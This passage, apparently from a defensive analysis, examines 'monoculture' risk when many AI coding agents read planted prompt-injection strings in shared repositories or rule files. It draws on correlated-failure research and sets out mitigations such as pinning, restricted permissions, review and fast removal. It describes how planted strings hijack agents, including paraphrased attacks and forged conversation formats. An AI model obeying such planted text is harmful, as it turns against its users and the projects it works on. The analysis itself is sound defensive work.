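In a monoculture, many users depend on the same component and so share its weaknesses. The word comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole field of identical plants. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) applied the idea to Microsoft, arguing that the dominance of its products endangered security.

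Freedom to Tinker (2004), a technology policy blog, says a common product suffers more from viruses and worms because attackers gain more by targeting it and because an infection spreads faster when most of the machines it reaches are vulnerable. The first reason applies directly to planted strings, since an attacker who tunes a string on the most popular agent gets the most victims. The second applies only if a hijacked agent copies the string to places where other agents will read it. Otherwise, every hijack comes from the original repository and its copies.

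*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which considers how insurers could cover losses from AI agents, distinguishes between these two risks. It uses "correlation" for a shared external trigger that harms separate users, and "systemic risk" for harm that arises from interactions between agents. A planted string fits the description of a correlation, and it would also be a systemic risk if agents passed it on.

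*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) applies the argument to algorithms and makes it more formal. It defines an algorithmic monoculture as many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. In its model, two firms take turns to hire one candidate each. Each firm can use its own imperfect ranking of the candidates or a more accurate ranking from a shared algorithm. The paper proves that, under fairly mild conditions, both firms can have good reason to choose the algorithm and yet make worse hires overall than if both had used their own rankings. The firm that hires second loses out because it has to take the next name on a list whose mistakes have already affected the other firm, whereas a separate ranking would give it a fresh judgement.

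That result attracted attention because it needs no attack or other shock, but this also limits how far the theorem applies to planted strings. Two developers whose agents read the same repository aren't competing for one candidate. Even in hiring, the harm may be modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the loss in a related model of a hiring market and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

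*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) gives a more useful measure for planted strings. It divides the rate at which several systems all fail the same person by the rate expected if the failures were independent. A ratio of 1 means no extra overlap. In the example with one strong string in ten, a string hijacks both instances in a random pair 2.5% of the time. Independence would give 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, so the ratio is 10.

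Bommasani and colleagues used the ratio to test whether systems that share components fail the same people more often. Training the systems on exactly the same data generally raised the ratio, while sharing a base model had mixed effects. In their image experiments, the failures of models trained separately from scratch overlapped more than those of models adapted from a shared base, and the method of adaptation also affected the overlap. Two agents that share a model could therefore fail quite differently, as GPT-5.4 did in Codex and OpenCode.

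*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the mistakes of models from different companies. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had publicly described a connection. A buyer who picks two vendors for safety may therefore get models that are more alike than expected.

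Kim and colleagues measured the 60% agreement only on questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't estimate how often a string hijacks two vendors' agents. That risk depends on how often both models fail, and failure rates differ greatly between recent models from different companies. A planted string also gives models one specific wrong action to take, so two models that obey it will almost always take the same action.

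Research on code that agents write comes a little closer. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus had five coding agents and 23 models produce 48 versions of the same program. Many versions failed in the same way. Using different agents and models helped, but the failures were far from independent. They were ordinary mistakes that nobody was trying to cause.

The monoculture argument rests on several claims, and the evidence on planted strings best supports the most basic one, that copies of one model in one product share a weakness. Gray Swan's reruns and the all-or-nothing results in the GitHub pipelines both suggest this. A small experiment reported in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) is also consistent with it. Researchers planted harmful rules in a GitHub file that a group of six agents relied on, and about half of the agents downstream complied.

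The claim that a mix of vendors would contain the damage has weaker support. It holds for strings that work only on weak models, but fails when a string also works on robust models or when the attacker supplies one string per vendor. There is hardly any direct evidence that thousands of agents would fail at nearly the same moment. That would also require many agents to read the string before anyone removes it, and no public record of a planted string shows how many agents read it.

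### The case for uniformity

Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, argue that the usual warning about monocultures oversimplifies and misleads. Their reasoning grew out of a 2007 workshop on a US Air Force plan to run almost identical software on all its desktop computers. The workshop's report, Schneider (2008), in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, divides attacks by what they exploit:

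| What the attack exploits | Effect of uniform software |
|---|---|
| Mistakes in how somebody set up a system | Helps, because experts can prepare one safe configuration for everyone |
| Errors in the software itself | Hurts, because every copy has the same error |
| Misplaced trust between connected systems | Can help, because a varied network is more likely to contain one weak system that opens the way to the rest |

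The workshop's participants believed that setup mistakes were the most common problem at the time, so they recommended that the Air Force go ahead. They expected attackers to turn to software errors afterwards and wanted defences ready.

Planted strings exploit weaknesses in both an agent's setup and its model. Leaving an access token where an agent can read it is a setup mistake, and one carefully prepared workflow could fix the mistake for thousands of projects. A model's tendency to obey a certain text is more like a software bug, since all agents that run that model share it.

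Birman and Schneider suggest countering shared errors with automated diversity, in which a program changes itself in random ways that don't affect what it does. For example, an operating system can put parts of a program at unpredictable places in memory, so an attack that relies on fixed locations crashes the program instead of taking control of it. This works because such attacks depend on small technical details, but many planted strings don't depend on exact wording. All ten paraphrases of each attack that Isbarov and colleagues placed in CLAUDE.md worked, so small random changes to what the model reads would probably not have stopped them. The method might work better against strings that forge the format of a conversation. If agent software marked real messages with a random code that changed every session, an attacker couldn't copy it in advance, although a model might still treat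 a poor imitation as real.

Bruce Schneier was one of Geer's co-authors in 2003, but he later criticised the argument in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010). He points out that running two systems costs more, and that a single system set up by experts is far safer than two set up by less skilled people. He also doubts that a little variety helps much. South American potatoes come in hundreds of varieties, but a company might manage only two operating systems, which he considers little better than one. The hypothetical example above suggests that this is slightly too strong, since mixing vendors cut hijacks from 4,000 to 2,700, but only because the string worked less well on vendors B and C.

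Uniformity also makes it easier to respond to an attack. A vendor that runs its model on its own servers can notice the same string in many separate sessions, and it can add a filter that protects every customer within hours. Suppose 1% of the agents that read a string warn about it and 10% obey it. If the vendor blocked the string at the first warning, about 100 agents would have read it by then, on average, and about ten would have obeyed. Three vendors that didn't share information would each have to wait for their own warning, so there would be about 30 hijacks in total.

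Real vendors are slower than that, because somebody has to recognise that a warning is genuine and work out what to block. Copies of a model also share the same chance of giving a warning. A string that never looks suspicious to one copy may never look suspicious to any of them, in which case even a million sessions would produce no warning. Privacy settings also limit the search for victims. Amplifying lists the enterprise features of 15 agents, and eight of them offer a plan under which the vendor keeps no data. Under that plan, the vendor can filter text as it arrives but can't look for earlier victims.

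### Lowering shared exposure

Some defences work whichever vendor's agent reads the string, because they limit how many agents receive it or what a hijacked agent can do.

A project that pins a dependency keeps using a fixed release until somebody changes it. Without pins, a poisoned release can reach every project at its next build. If projects use pins and 5% of those not yet updated move to the new release each day, just under 10% will have received the string when the maintainer withdraws the release after two days. Pinning the exact revision of a review workflow or shared rule file copied from elsewhere slows the spread in the same way.

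A pin only delays exposure, so it helps if somebody discovers the string in the meantime. If every project waited a week before updating, there would be fewer early users to notice a problem, and detection would depend more on people who inspect new releases without using them. A pin can also keep a bad version in place, as a pin to jqwik 1.10.0 would. Pinning the agent software can similarly block a vendor's security fix.

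Restricted permissions reduce the harm even when the string is effective. If a sandbox and network rules stopped 80% of the harmful actions, only 1,000 of the 5,000 hijacks in the bad case would cause harm. The most useful restrictions keep passwords and access tokens away from an agent that is reading a stranger's code. They do little against harm that the agent can cause through its normal work, such as approving flawed code, which still happened after Isbarov and colleagues tightened their workflows.

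Human review can catch some of what permissions allow, but many projects skip it. In a sample of 268 merged pull requests by agents in larger or better-known repositories, Amplifying found that 56% had no human reviewer. A second agent is an imperfect substitute. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that agents built on the same model tend to share blind spots, which makes them worse at correcting each other's errors. A reviewing agent should therefore run a different model and see the proposed change without the file that may have misled the agent that wrote it.

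Fast removal limits how many agents read the string. If people clone the project in the opening example at a steady rate, 1,200 hijacks in a 30-day month is 40 a day. Removing the string after one day would leave about 40 hijacks, and removing it after a week about 280. Fast removal helps less with a popular new release, because many people download it in the first few hours.

When the code host or package registry removes the malicious content, it protects all vendors' customers at once, even if the attacker wrote a separate string for each product. But this doesn't delete copies that people have already downloaded, so the host or registry also has to tell users which versions contained the string. Users can then delete those copies and check what their agents did.
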